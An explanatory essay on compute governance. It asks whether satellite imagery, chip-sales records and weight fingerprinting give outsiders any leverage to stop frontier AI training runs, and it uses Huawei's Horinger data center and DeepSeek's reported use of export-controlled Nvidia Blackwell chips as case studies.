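# Visibility without leverage: whether seeing a large AI training run gives any power to stop it

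## What a large training run shows to outsiders, and what stopping it would take

A training run is the weeks or months of computation that produce an AI model. Computers process an enormous amount of text and other data and keep adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Training the most capable models, called frontier models, takes a data center large enough for people in other countries to find. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in the research group's public directory of such sites, describes one in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of power for its computers and a capital cost of about $6.4 billion. These estimates rest largely on satellite images and company statements.

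Suppose an analyst in a foreign ministry has that entry in front of her, and her minister asks what anyone can do about the site. The analyst has visibility, which is an outsider's ability to learn that a training site or run exists, how large it is and what it is for. The minister wants leverage, which is an outsider's ability to make the developer stop, shrink or delay a run. Visibility may not bring leverage. Ikle (1960) made an early version of this point about arms control in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, arguing that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless he fears that the consequences will outweigh his gains.

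Recent work on AI agreements has mostly focused on detecting violations. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, end their analysis at the discovery of a violation and leave the response open. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list sanctions, export controls and even attacks among the possible responses, but their study is about how to check that a party keeps an agreement.

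### What a run needs, and what outsiders can see

Specialists measure the work in a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and call the amount of calculation a run uses or a site can supply "compute". Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A 2024 iPad Pro would need some 400,000 years to do as much, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, so developers spread the work over many chips. They usually measure a site's capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of an H100, a data-center chip from the American firm Nvidia that can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers.

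Grok 4's training used roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. At full speed, that many chips would perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, but no developer reaches full speed. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% of full speed for the main phase of training. At 30%, the run would last a little over three months. Sites have grown a good deal since, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

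The chips exchange data throughout the run, so engineers pack them close together, which concentrates the heat. A single Nvidia rack, a cabinet about two meters tall, holds 72 chips and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid has to carry it to chillers or cooling towers, which must stand outdoors. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves the ChatGPT developer OpenAI, will need about as much electricity as Seattle. Around 3,000 people were working there in July 2025.

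Outsiders can detect much of this. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Because diesel generators pollute the air, an American operator normally needs an air quality permit, and the application may include blueprints and the owner's name. Chip sales also leave records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including builders and maintenance staff, and any of them could become a whistleblower or an intelligence source.

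Epoch AI estimates that its directory covers only 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30% to 79%. Small sites are the hardest to detect. In the one open test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program that classifies satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and missed every one below. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a shipping container. A training run of Grok 4's size is well above the 10-megawatt threshold, though Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a determined state could hide even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

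A data center's purpose is much harder to establish than its size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. Epoch AI's analysts do better, partly because they often already have a news report or permit when they examine an image. But even when outsiders know that a building is an AI data center, they can't tell from its appearance what its chips are being used for. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and development and half to serve users. Within research and development, Denain and Wu find that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, and 12% and 23% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data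 and unreleased models. At any given moment, then, a busy data center is probably doing something other than the training run an analyst is worried about.

### Compute as a point of control

The case for turning visibility into policy rests on a well-known argument by Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024). In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, they proposed that governments could govern AI through compute, because it combines four properties that data, algorithms and trained models do not. It is detectable, for the reasons above. It is excludable, because whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by cutting its power. It is quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. And it comes from very few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch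 firm ASML makes, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-center graphics chips when the paper appeared.

Algorithms are harder to restrict than computing power. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, but two people cannot use the same computing power at the same time. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

However, an observer who can detect a training site may not be able to exclude anyone from using its chips. Anybody who buys a satellite image can detect a site, but according to Sastry and colleagues, the power to exclude belongs to whoever possesses the chips. Before a sale, that is the supplier, whose government can forbid the sale through export controls, a state's rules on which goods its firms may sell to which foreign buyers. After delivery to a foreign developer or cloud company, that company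 holds the power and the supplier's government loses it. Chips with a remote off switch would be an exception, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the political objection that they would concentrate control in a handful of chip-producing states, at present chiefly the United States.

Two governments can therefore study the same photograph of a training site and have quite different options. If the site runs on American chips and needs more of them, the United States can refuse the next shipment. A country that makes no chips, memory or lithography machines can detect the site but has nothing to withhold from it.

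### Kinds of developer and ways to act

Much also depends on who is doing the training. A great power, in practice the United States or China, can power a site from its own grid, has at least part of a chip industry, and can retaliate against anyone who interferes. A national project is a smaller state's own programme, which will usually depend on foreign chips. A sheltered private firm is one whose government protects it, so that complaints from abroad have no effect. These categories overlap, since a great power may shelter a firm. Electricity supply gives some idea of how much countries differ. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that the largest data center then planned, at 3.3 gigawatts, would take about 0.25% of China's power but 9% of Britain's.

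Any of these developers is a non-cooperating actor if its government will not hold it to limits set by another state or a treaty. The term implies no judgement of who is right, and it applies equally to a Chinese laboratory that ignores American limits and an American laboratory that ignores Chinese ones.

An outsider can try to stop a training run in four ways. Denial means withholding something the developer needs, such as chips. Coercion means trying to change the developer's choice by threatening a penalty, such as sanctions or the end of a security guarantee. Sabotage means damaging the project by covert, cyber or military means. Threatening sabotage is a form of coercion, and one proposal would have rival states deter each other this way. Under an agreement, the developer's government accepts limits, most likely because others accept them too, and has to let someone verify that it keeps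 them.

### Five conditions for control

Visibility becomes control only where five conditions hold together: recognition, a lever, will, time and durability. The later sections test each case against them.

Recognition means the observer can tell what the run is. A photograph of new chillers is not enough to establish that, but the photograph combined with an engineer's account of the model in training might be. Baker and colleagues write of a "large leap" between locating a data center and determining how it is used. An outsider who misjudges the use may face all the consequences of intervening against a site that was only being used to answer customers' questions, while the run continues somewhere else.

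A lever is something the developer needs and the observer can withhold or destroy. A state whose firms make the memory for the developer's chips has one. Such a lever can be strong. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. This example applies only to a state that controls Nvidia's exports.

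Will is the observer's capacity to bear the consequences of using the lever. A chip exporter has to give up revenue, and a state that bombs a data center has to expect retaliation. In *The Closing Window*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) accepts that leaders might refuse to commit to military enforcement. But he thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to enforce the limits on others. That seems plausible inside an agreement, but it is less reassuring when the government that wants a rival's run stopped intends to continue its own.

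AI differs from heavier industries most in its timing, because an observer has to act before the run ends and the developer copies the model. Cutting the power in the sixth week would interrupt the run, but cutting it after the final week would do little if a copy of the weights is already elsewhere. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but Barnett points out that a single cluster of only a few chips can run the finished model. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training already leaves many copies on different machines, and nobody has found a way to prove to another state that every copy is gone.

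The window is also narrower than the length of a frontier run suggests. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of that size in a month. Developers have used the extra capacity mainly to attempt larger runs. Epoch AI finds that frontier training times have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that developers have economic reasons not to extend them beyond around nine months. But a developer satisfied with an older level of compute could finish within days. A site like Abilene takes about two years to build, so outsiders get most of their warning during construction, when they know least about what will be trained there.

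Durability means that the developer cannot soon replace, move or hide what it lost. Destroying a hall of chips meets this condition only if the owner can neither buy new ones nor switch to a second hall. The evidence on whether China could replace lost chips is mixed. Epoch AI projects that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its chip output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. But a developer does not need to match Nvidia to train a large model. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a report by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators.

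Better algorithms also weaken an outsider's leverage over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If an outsider cuts a developer's compute to a tenth, the developer can still reach its original target about two years late at the slow end of that range, or roughly seven months late at the fast end. The frontier will have moved by then, so the delay may satisfy a government that only wanted to stay ahead, but not one that wanted to prevent anyone from ever building the model.

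## Huawei's data center at Horinger: what satellites reveal about a site in China

The site belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, and is in the Horinger New Area of Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia. Huawei never hid it. China Daily's *Huawei cloud data center starts up in Hohhot* (2023) reported the groundbreaking ceremony on October 8, 2023, the site's area of 398 hectares, and its planned capacity of over a million servers. That total includes ordinary servers that store files and run websites, so the site's AI computing capacity could be very large or very small. Three years later, Epoch AI estimated the AI share from commercial satellite images and public records. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) condenses the longer report on Epoch AI's website.

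### From cooling units to computing capacity

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so an analyst can estimate how much electricity a building's computers use from how much heat the building can remove. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity can be predicted closely from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans, all of which a good satellite image shows. Multiplying the capacity per unit by the number of units gives the heat the building can remove. Lights and power supplies also give off heat, so the analyst divides this figure by an overhead factor to get the IT power, the electricity available to the computers.

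The method has worked well where someone could check it. On a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in the building's permit converts to almost exactly the same capacity. Epoch AI estimates that four out of five of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

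The analyst has to identify the cooling equipment correctly. When Epoch AI first applied its cooling-tower formula to a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Designs also vary by region. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a layout with no central chiller plant, which is common there but still rare in the United States.

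The Horinger campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. In an image from August 18, 2026, two buildings in the South zone have many cooling towers and chillers on their roofs. Of two buildings in the North zone, one has three towers and several small chillers, and the other has no visible cooling equipment. These roofs had not changed for at least six months, so the builders were probably not just waiting for more equipment. Because AI servers give off much more heat than ordinary ones, Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and excluded it. The cooling model gave a total of 286 megawatts of IT power for the remaining four apparently finished buildings, two in the South zone and two in the West.

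This total is what the four buildings could support. To find out how much of it was in use, the researchers looked for evidence that the machines were on. One image shows what seems to be water vapor condensing above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have colored "ghosts" because the satellite records different colors at slightly different moments and the blades move in between. Cars parked outside one South zone building also suggested that it was in use. Three of the four buildings showed such signs. The fourth, in the West zone, looked complete but idle in August, and a local government announcement dates its completion filing to around September 23.

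Epoch AI also assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, the rate reported for the Horinger New Area as a whole. At that rate, all four buildings would draw about 216 megawatts, and the three in operation draw the 170 megawatts given in the directory. The campus has grown one building at a time:

| Date | Building entering service | IT power in use | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 (West) | 42 MW | 19,000 |
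| May 2026 | Building 4 (South) | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5 (South) | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (estimate) | Building 2 (West) | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (projection) | Building 6 (South) | 351 MW | 141,000 |

Estimating the chips takes more guesswork than estimating the power, because the chips are indoors. Cottier and Bye inferred their type from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that a chip enters service four months after it is sold. On that basis, the first building contains mostly Huawei's Ascend 910C, with some of the older 910B, and the others contain only the 910C. Dividing the site's power by the power needed for each chip and its share of the server gives about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs in operation. According to Huawei's disclosures, a 910C is equivalent to around 0.76 of an H100, and the total comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with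 a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

That interval is wider than the cooling model's usual error, presumably because outsiders don't know exactly which chips are in the racks or how full they are. The choice of chip matters a lot. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes another Chinese site with 169 megawatts of IT power, almost the same as Horinger, but an estimated capacity of only 32,000 H100-equivalents. Comparing the two sites by electricity alone would miss this difference in capacity.

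The Horinger figure is consistent with Huawei's chip sales. Huawei had sold about 907,000 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so the campus would account for 11% of them, a plausible share for one of the largest sites in China. Cottier and Bye think only two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed it. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest site, has about 14 times as much capacity, partly because American export controls have kept Huawei's chips behind Nvidia's in performance and efficiency.

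### The largest run the site could support

Cottier and Bye estimate the site's capacity and do not convert it into a training run. A rough calculation, which is not theirs, can do so. Suppose that all the chips worked on one model for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), that each H100-equivalent could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that the chips averaged 40% of that speed. The run would then use

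81,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The two ends of the 90% interval give about 1.1 × 10²⁶ and 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second is roughly the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers, which is half its speed on the 8-bit numbers that Epoch AI uses to count H100-equivalents. It also fits Huawei's chips well. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs at 3 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations a second. At that rate, 105,000 of the chips would manage 8.2 × 10¹⁹, close to the 8.1 × 10¹⁹ assumed here. If the developer could train entirely at the 8-bit rate, the run would double to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as Grok 4 took. If the chips averaged only 15% of full speed, the low end of Denain and Wu's range, the 16-bit figure would fall to about 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

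The satellite images therefore set an upper limit on the training Horinger could do. With the buildings now in operation, it could match Grok 4's training in three months only on favorable assumptions, and it could not come close to a run ten times that size. The limit rises in proportion to the length of the run. This helps a government judge how far behind China is, and it may well reassure one that had believed the announcement's figure of a million servers. But the calculation sets no lower limit, because the same chips may have been just as busy without training any large model.

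### Recognizing a run

Huawei's documents indicate that the campus has "hypernode" servers, which are primarily for training large models and for inference (answering users' requests). The documents do not establish which of the two the chips are doing, and Cottier and Bye expect the campus to serve a diverse set of users and applications. Observing the fans does not distinguish training from inference, since both produce heat.

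A continuous record of the site's electricity use might be more informative. Epoch AI notes in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* that the load of a training run is fairly predictable, while inference and research fluctuate far more. Satellite images are too infrequent to show this difference. The Horinger entry in Epoch AI's directory has seven high-resolution images for the three years since construction began, and its timeline has a gap of almost nine months between June 2025 and March 2026, long enough for nearly three consecutive 90-day runs.

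*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, gives image prices of roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Horinger covers about four square kilometers, so even a poor country could afford to photograph it every week. Weekly images would show more precisely when each building opened but reveal little more about the work inside.

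The images also don't show whose model the chips are training, or whether they are training one at all. Huawei owns the chips at Horinger, but companies often rent computing capacity from one another and keep the arrangement secret. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, on a comparable site elsewhere in Inner Mongolia, describes ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, as "possibly" the owner and user of the chips there. The best evidence of training at that site is a statement by its operator, VNET, that the campus is oriented toward large language models and handles training-related requests.

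An outsider who learned that a run was under way would still have to guess at the method and the result. OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 but was state-of-the-art on its release, so ranking the two by training compute would have put them in the wrong order by capability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes this to OpenAI's progress in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on large amounts of data.

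Specialists disagree about how serious these limits are. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research compute governance, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use because it is difficult to extract the number of chips, their type and their power consumption. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that images cannot show hardware indoors, but argues that they provide an independent check on construction and a broad estimate of capacity. The evidence from Horinger partly supports both views. Epoch AI made a reasonable estimate of power from the roofs, but for the number and type of chips it needed sales estimates, a reported occupancy rate and Huawei's own disclosures. Satellites cannot supply any of these, and Huawei could stop publishing some of them.

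### Dispersed, smaller and hidden runs

Horinger is convenient for outsiders to study because its AI buildings stand on one campus and Huawei announced it in advance, but future training runs may take place elsewhere.

A developer could spread a single run over many data centers. Each site keeps a copy of the model and processes part of each batch of data. The sites then exchange their calculated adjustments, and every copy receives the same combined update. Epoch AI worked through a 10-gigawatt run of this kind at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber. Each batch would take about five seconds to process and about 0.22 seconds to synchronize, so a 100-day run would take at most five extra days. The network would cost around $410 million, adding less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers. Nvidia had already tested a similar approach on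 a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

China is already trying to link its data centers. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, describes a national network launched in 2022 to pool computing power across the country, much like an electrical grid. But sending separate jobs to whichever sites have room is far easier than running one job across all of them, because separate jobs do not have to exchange huge updates every few seconds. The network is therefore evidence that China is interested in pooling compute, but not that it can train a frontier model across many sites.

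Dispersal would not make a frontier run invisible. The smallest site in Epoch AI's example has 300 megawatts, slightly more than the four buildings at Horinger could support together. Heim and Pilz told the AI policy publication Transformer that fears about decentralized training are overstated. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, only around a dozen companies own enough compute for a frontier run, however they divide it, and a government could follow their chip purchases. Cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of compute, and could share that information to catch a customer splitting a run among several of them. Laying the fiber between sites would also require large construction projects, which are easy to track.

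Much of this argument applies only when a government is monitoring companies that are subject to its laws. The US government could require American cloud companies to report their largest customers, but it has no such authority over Huawei. A foreign observer has to rely mostly on watching construction and on estimates of chip sales.

Dispersed training may also become harder to track. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on the tasks it attempts, requires fewer updates between chips than initial training. Transformer warns that if it becomes a larger part of development, companies may no longer need the big facilities and fiber links that make dispersed training easy to track. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, cautioned that this was highly uncertain. For now, companies have good reasons to stay with large campuses. A dispersed run has more points of failure, is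 harder to engineer, and requires permits in many places. Epoch AI expects developers to disperse training only when they can't get enough power at one site.

Runs could also become smaller. GPT-5 is an example, although Epoch AI expected OpenAI's later models to use more compute than GPT-4.5 once the company had scaled up post-training. Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The most ambitious runs may therefore become easier to see, while better algorithms may let developers use buildings that nobody has thought to photograph to train models that once needed a conspicuous campus.

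*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide a training cluster on the seabed. It considers a run on 100,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat more than Horinger is thought to have, and finds the idea feasible, but only for a well-resourced state willing to accept great expense and delay for concealment. Power and cooling would be manageable. The main difficulty would be repairs, because many faults in large clusters require a technician to reconnect or clean a part by hand. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

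The underwater data centers built so far are also much smaller than a frontier training run would need. In its largest experiment, Microsoft ran 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years, using 240 kilowatts. Teague and colleagues estimate that a frontier run would need 150 to 200 megawatts. Microsoft's servers failed at about one-eighth the rate of equivalent machines on land, but nobody could repair those that failed until the capsule came back up. Microsoft formally ended the project in 2024.

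An underwater data center would be much easier to detect from its construction and maintenance than from its heat and noise once it was running. Construction and maintenance depend on a small number of known shipyards and on specialized cable-laying ships, of which the world has only about 60. Heat and noise would be unreliable evidence, especially for observers without access to the surrounding waters. Teague and colleagues conclude that concealment is less likely under water than on land, where maintenance is easier.

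All these alternatives would be more expensive, slower or less reliable for a developer. Huawei has had little reason to accept those drawbacks, since discovery has not exposed Horinger to any obvious danger. If a treaty or a credible threat gave foreigners real power over such sites, developers would have more reason to hide them. Outsiders found Horinger easily, but that may be a poor guide to what they would find if discovery led to punishment.

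### Who could switch it off

Even if the analyst proved that Huawei was training a frontier model at Horinger, her minister would struggle to find a way to stop the training.

The chips are already in the buildings, and some of their silicon may well be Taiwanese. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced about three million dies, the pieces of silicon from which chips are assembled, for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company in breach of export controls. Huawei used them for its 910B and 910C chips. Better enforcement could have stopped those dies at the factory, but neither Taiwan nor the United States can now take them back.

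The power supply offers no better way to stop a training run. China Daily's *Hohhot's role key in 'East Data, West Computing' strategy* (2026) describes wind turbines on the prairie that supply servers in the Horinger New Area. The supply chain for such power can be very local. At the campus in Ulanqab that Tan and colleagues visited, the Chinese owner builds its own wind farms and the power line from them, and its turbine blade factory is across the road. The owner delivered the first 120 megawatts within a year, at a fifth of American costs.

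The land is under Chinese control as well, and the authorities want the data centers. Satellite images show that builders demolished villages to make room for the Horinger campus, and Tan and colleagues found none of the public opposition in Inner Mongolia that developers face in Texas. *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that the region's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years. A foreign government probably cannot count on a local planning dispute or a sympathetic regulator.

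Using force against the site would not depend on Huawei's suppliers, but it would mean attacking a nuclear-armed great power to destroy a small part of its computing capacity. Cottier and Bye estimate that almost nine in ten of the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026 were outside Horinger.

Foreign suppliers still have some influence over what Huawei can build next. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory as Huawei's main constraint until about 2028, and Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* notes that China can put up a one-gigawatt building much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. If memory stays scarce, Building 6 at Horinger, which can reportedly hold 100,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips, might open late or partly empty, but the roughly 113,000 chips in the buildings already operating would keep running.

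## DeepSeek's training on banned American chips

DeepSeek, an AI developer based in Hangzhou, has trained its best-known models on American chips, whereas Horinger runs on Huawei's own. In early 2025 those models rivaled some of the best from the United States, although the US government had been restricting chip sales to China since October 2022. Withholding chips is probably the strongest peaceful leverage any government has over a foreign training run, but DeepSeek's case shows that a developer can still train competitive models when some of the chips get through.

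### From the first report to the release of V4

In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported, citing six people, that DeepSeek was training its next major model on thousands of smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. Blackwell succeeded Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. US rules bar the sale to China of the B200, a common Blackwell chip equal to about 2.5 H100s.

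The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* summarizes the route that these people described. Data centers in Southeast Asia bought the chips legally, and Nvidia or a partner company installed them and checked that they worked. Dealers later took the servers apart, got the parts through customs by deception and rebuilt the servers in China. They preferred servers with eight chips, which are easier to transport. According to Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the servers left only after passing an inspection by the companies that develop them. An inspector could therefore have accurately reported that every chip was in place shortly before they were all removed. Nvidia said it had no evidence of such "phantom data centers" and followed up any report of smuggling.

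American officials already knew that chips might be leaving Southeast Asia in this way. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said Washington had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips so that servers would not "suddenly move to another ship", as Fortune (2025) reported. The request was not specific to DeepSeek. On February 23, 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that the US government believed DeepSeek had Blackwells, the first public confirmation of that belief.

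Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports the official's claim that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwells. The official said the chips were "likely" clustered at DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia, the region that also contains Horinger, but would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained them. The official expected the company to remove technical indicators that might reveal their use. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters, and the Chinese embassy in Washington criticized American export controls in general terms.

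DeepSeek released the model, V4, in April 2026 in a large version, V4-Pro, and a smaller one, V4-Flash. At that point, the public evidence about its chips consisted of statements by unnamed people. The official and The Information's sources agreed on the type of chip, but they may have relied on the same information.

### Traces in the published weights

The first technical evidence came from the model weights that DeepSeek publishes for anyone to download. On November 12, 2026, Will DePue released Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a study of what the weights show about the hardware used to train them.

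Before training starts, a developer sets the model's weights to pseudorandom numbers. A program generates them from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. On an AI chip, many threads generate the numbers in parallel. The thread count depends on how many processor cores the chip has, so different chips arrange the numbers differently. Training then adjusts the weights, but a faint trace of their initial values remains. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and arrangement for those that best matched the traces.

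V4-Flash matched a chip with 148 cores, which means a B200 or B300. V4-Pro matched one with 152 cores, which means a GB200 or GB300. All four are Blackwell chips. DeepSeek's previous main model, V3, matched Hopper, which agrees with the company's statement that it had used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Four other recent models, from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, also matched Blackwell.

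Chance is a very unlikely explanation. In a search of this size, the best accidental match should be about 8 sigma above random variation, and the strongest evidence for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 sigma above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. For V4-Flash, DePue reproduced the match on physical Blackwell chips and ruled out the only alternative he had found, a specially configured AMD chip that is also restricted. He considers that alternative very unlikely for V4-Pro.

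The study establishes which chips DeepSeek used to create the starting values. It is natural to infer that DeepSeek trained V4 on the same chips, since a company would have little reason to start on scarce hardware and then switch, but DePue does not treat this as proved. He also does not claim to know where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone broke the law.

The GB200s and GB300s in the results fit awkwardly with the smuggling story. The Information's sources described servers with eight chips, which would suit the B200s or B300s behind V4-Flash, but Nvidia mainly sells the GB200 and GB300 in racks of 72, which are much heavier and need liquid cooling. Smugglers may have moved whole racks, or DeepSeek may have rented them in another country, which American rules generally allowed at the time. DeepSeek's access to Blackwells is now about as certain as outside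 evidence can make it, but the claim that its chips were in Inner Mongolia still rests on one official, who said only that it was "likely".

DePue also estimated how large the runs were. He multiplied each model's active parameters (the weights it uses for any one piece of text) by the amount of training data and by six, which gives the approximate number of operations. He then assumed that the chips averaged 35% of full speed for two to three months. On those assumptions, V4-Pro would have needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, with a wider range of 750 to 6,000. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, and DeepSeek has said it used 2,048.

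At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, V4-Pro's chips come to between 5,000 and 6,250 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of the capacity at Horinger. The cluster is also well below 10 megawatts, and the satellite program in Koopmanschap and Barten's test missed every data center under that size. Anyone searching Inner Mongolia from above could easily have missed a building that held only this cluster.

### What export controls can reach

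Export controls let the United States deny advanced chips to certain buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, requires a license for these sales and decides whether to grant it. On paper, the requirement applies wherever a chip goes, because it covers exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country.

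BIS can threaten a server maker with prosecution or a Malaysian data center with the loss of its next order. It has no such leverage over DeepSeek, because it was already refusing to license Blackwells for China and cannot switch off those that got in. The controls can therefore prevent or shrink a run only by limiting the supply of chips before the run starts.

The supply has depended on rules that Washington has revised many times, sometimes loosening them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, cover much of this history.

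| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Commerce restricts the sale of advanced chips to China |
| October 2023 | Commerce tightens the restrictions and widens their scope |
| January 2025 | The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| April 2025 | Commerce requires a license for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
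| July 2025 | Washington lifts the H20 restrictions, and China then restricts H20 imports itself |
| January 2026 | BIS opens H200 sales to China to case-by-case review |
| May 2026 | Commerce issues guidance that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licenses too |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies |

The H200 decision was the largest step toward selling more chips to China. President Trump announced it in December 2025, the same month as The Information's report on DeepSeek. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put it into effect by having BIS review each license application case by case instead of presuming refusal. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, which would give Chinese laboratories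 access to about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture that year (IFP 2026).

Supporters of the sales, including White House adviser David Sacks and Nvidia, argued that American chips would discourage Chinese firms such as Huawei from redoubling their efforts to catch up. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Reuters that the DeepSeek case showed the danger of the sales. He argued that if Chinese companies were already violating export controls, Washington could not expect them to obey license conditions. His argument is somewhat persuasive, because checking how a buyer uses a chip is even harder than checking whether the buyer has it.

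In February, disagreement over those conditions was still holding up the shipments. By March, Nvidia was starting up H200 production for Chinese customers, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). Legal sales would also make DePue's test less useful for the older generation of chips. Nobody could tell from the weights whether a developer had used a smuggled H100 or a licensed H200, because both leave the same trace.

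### Resale through third countries

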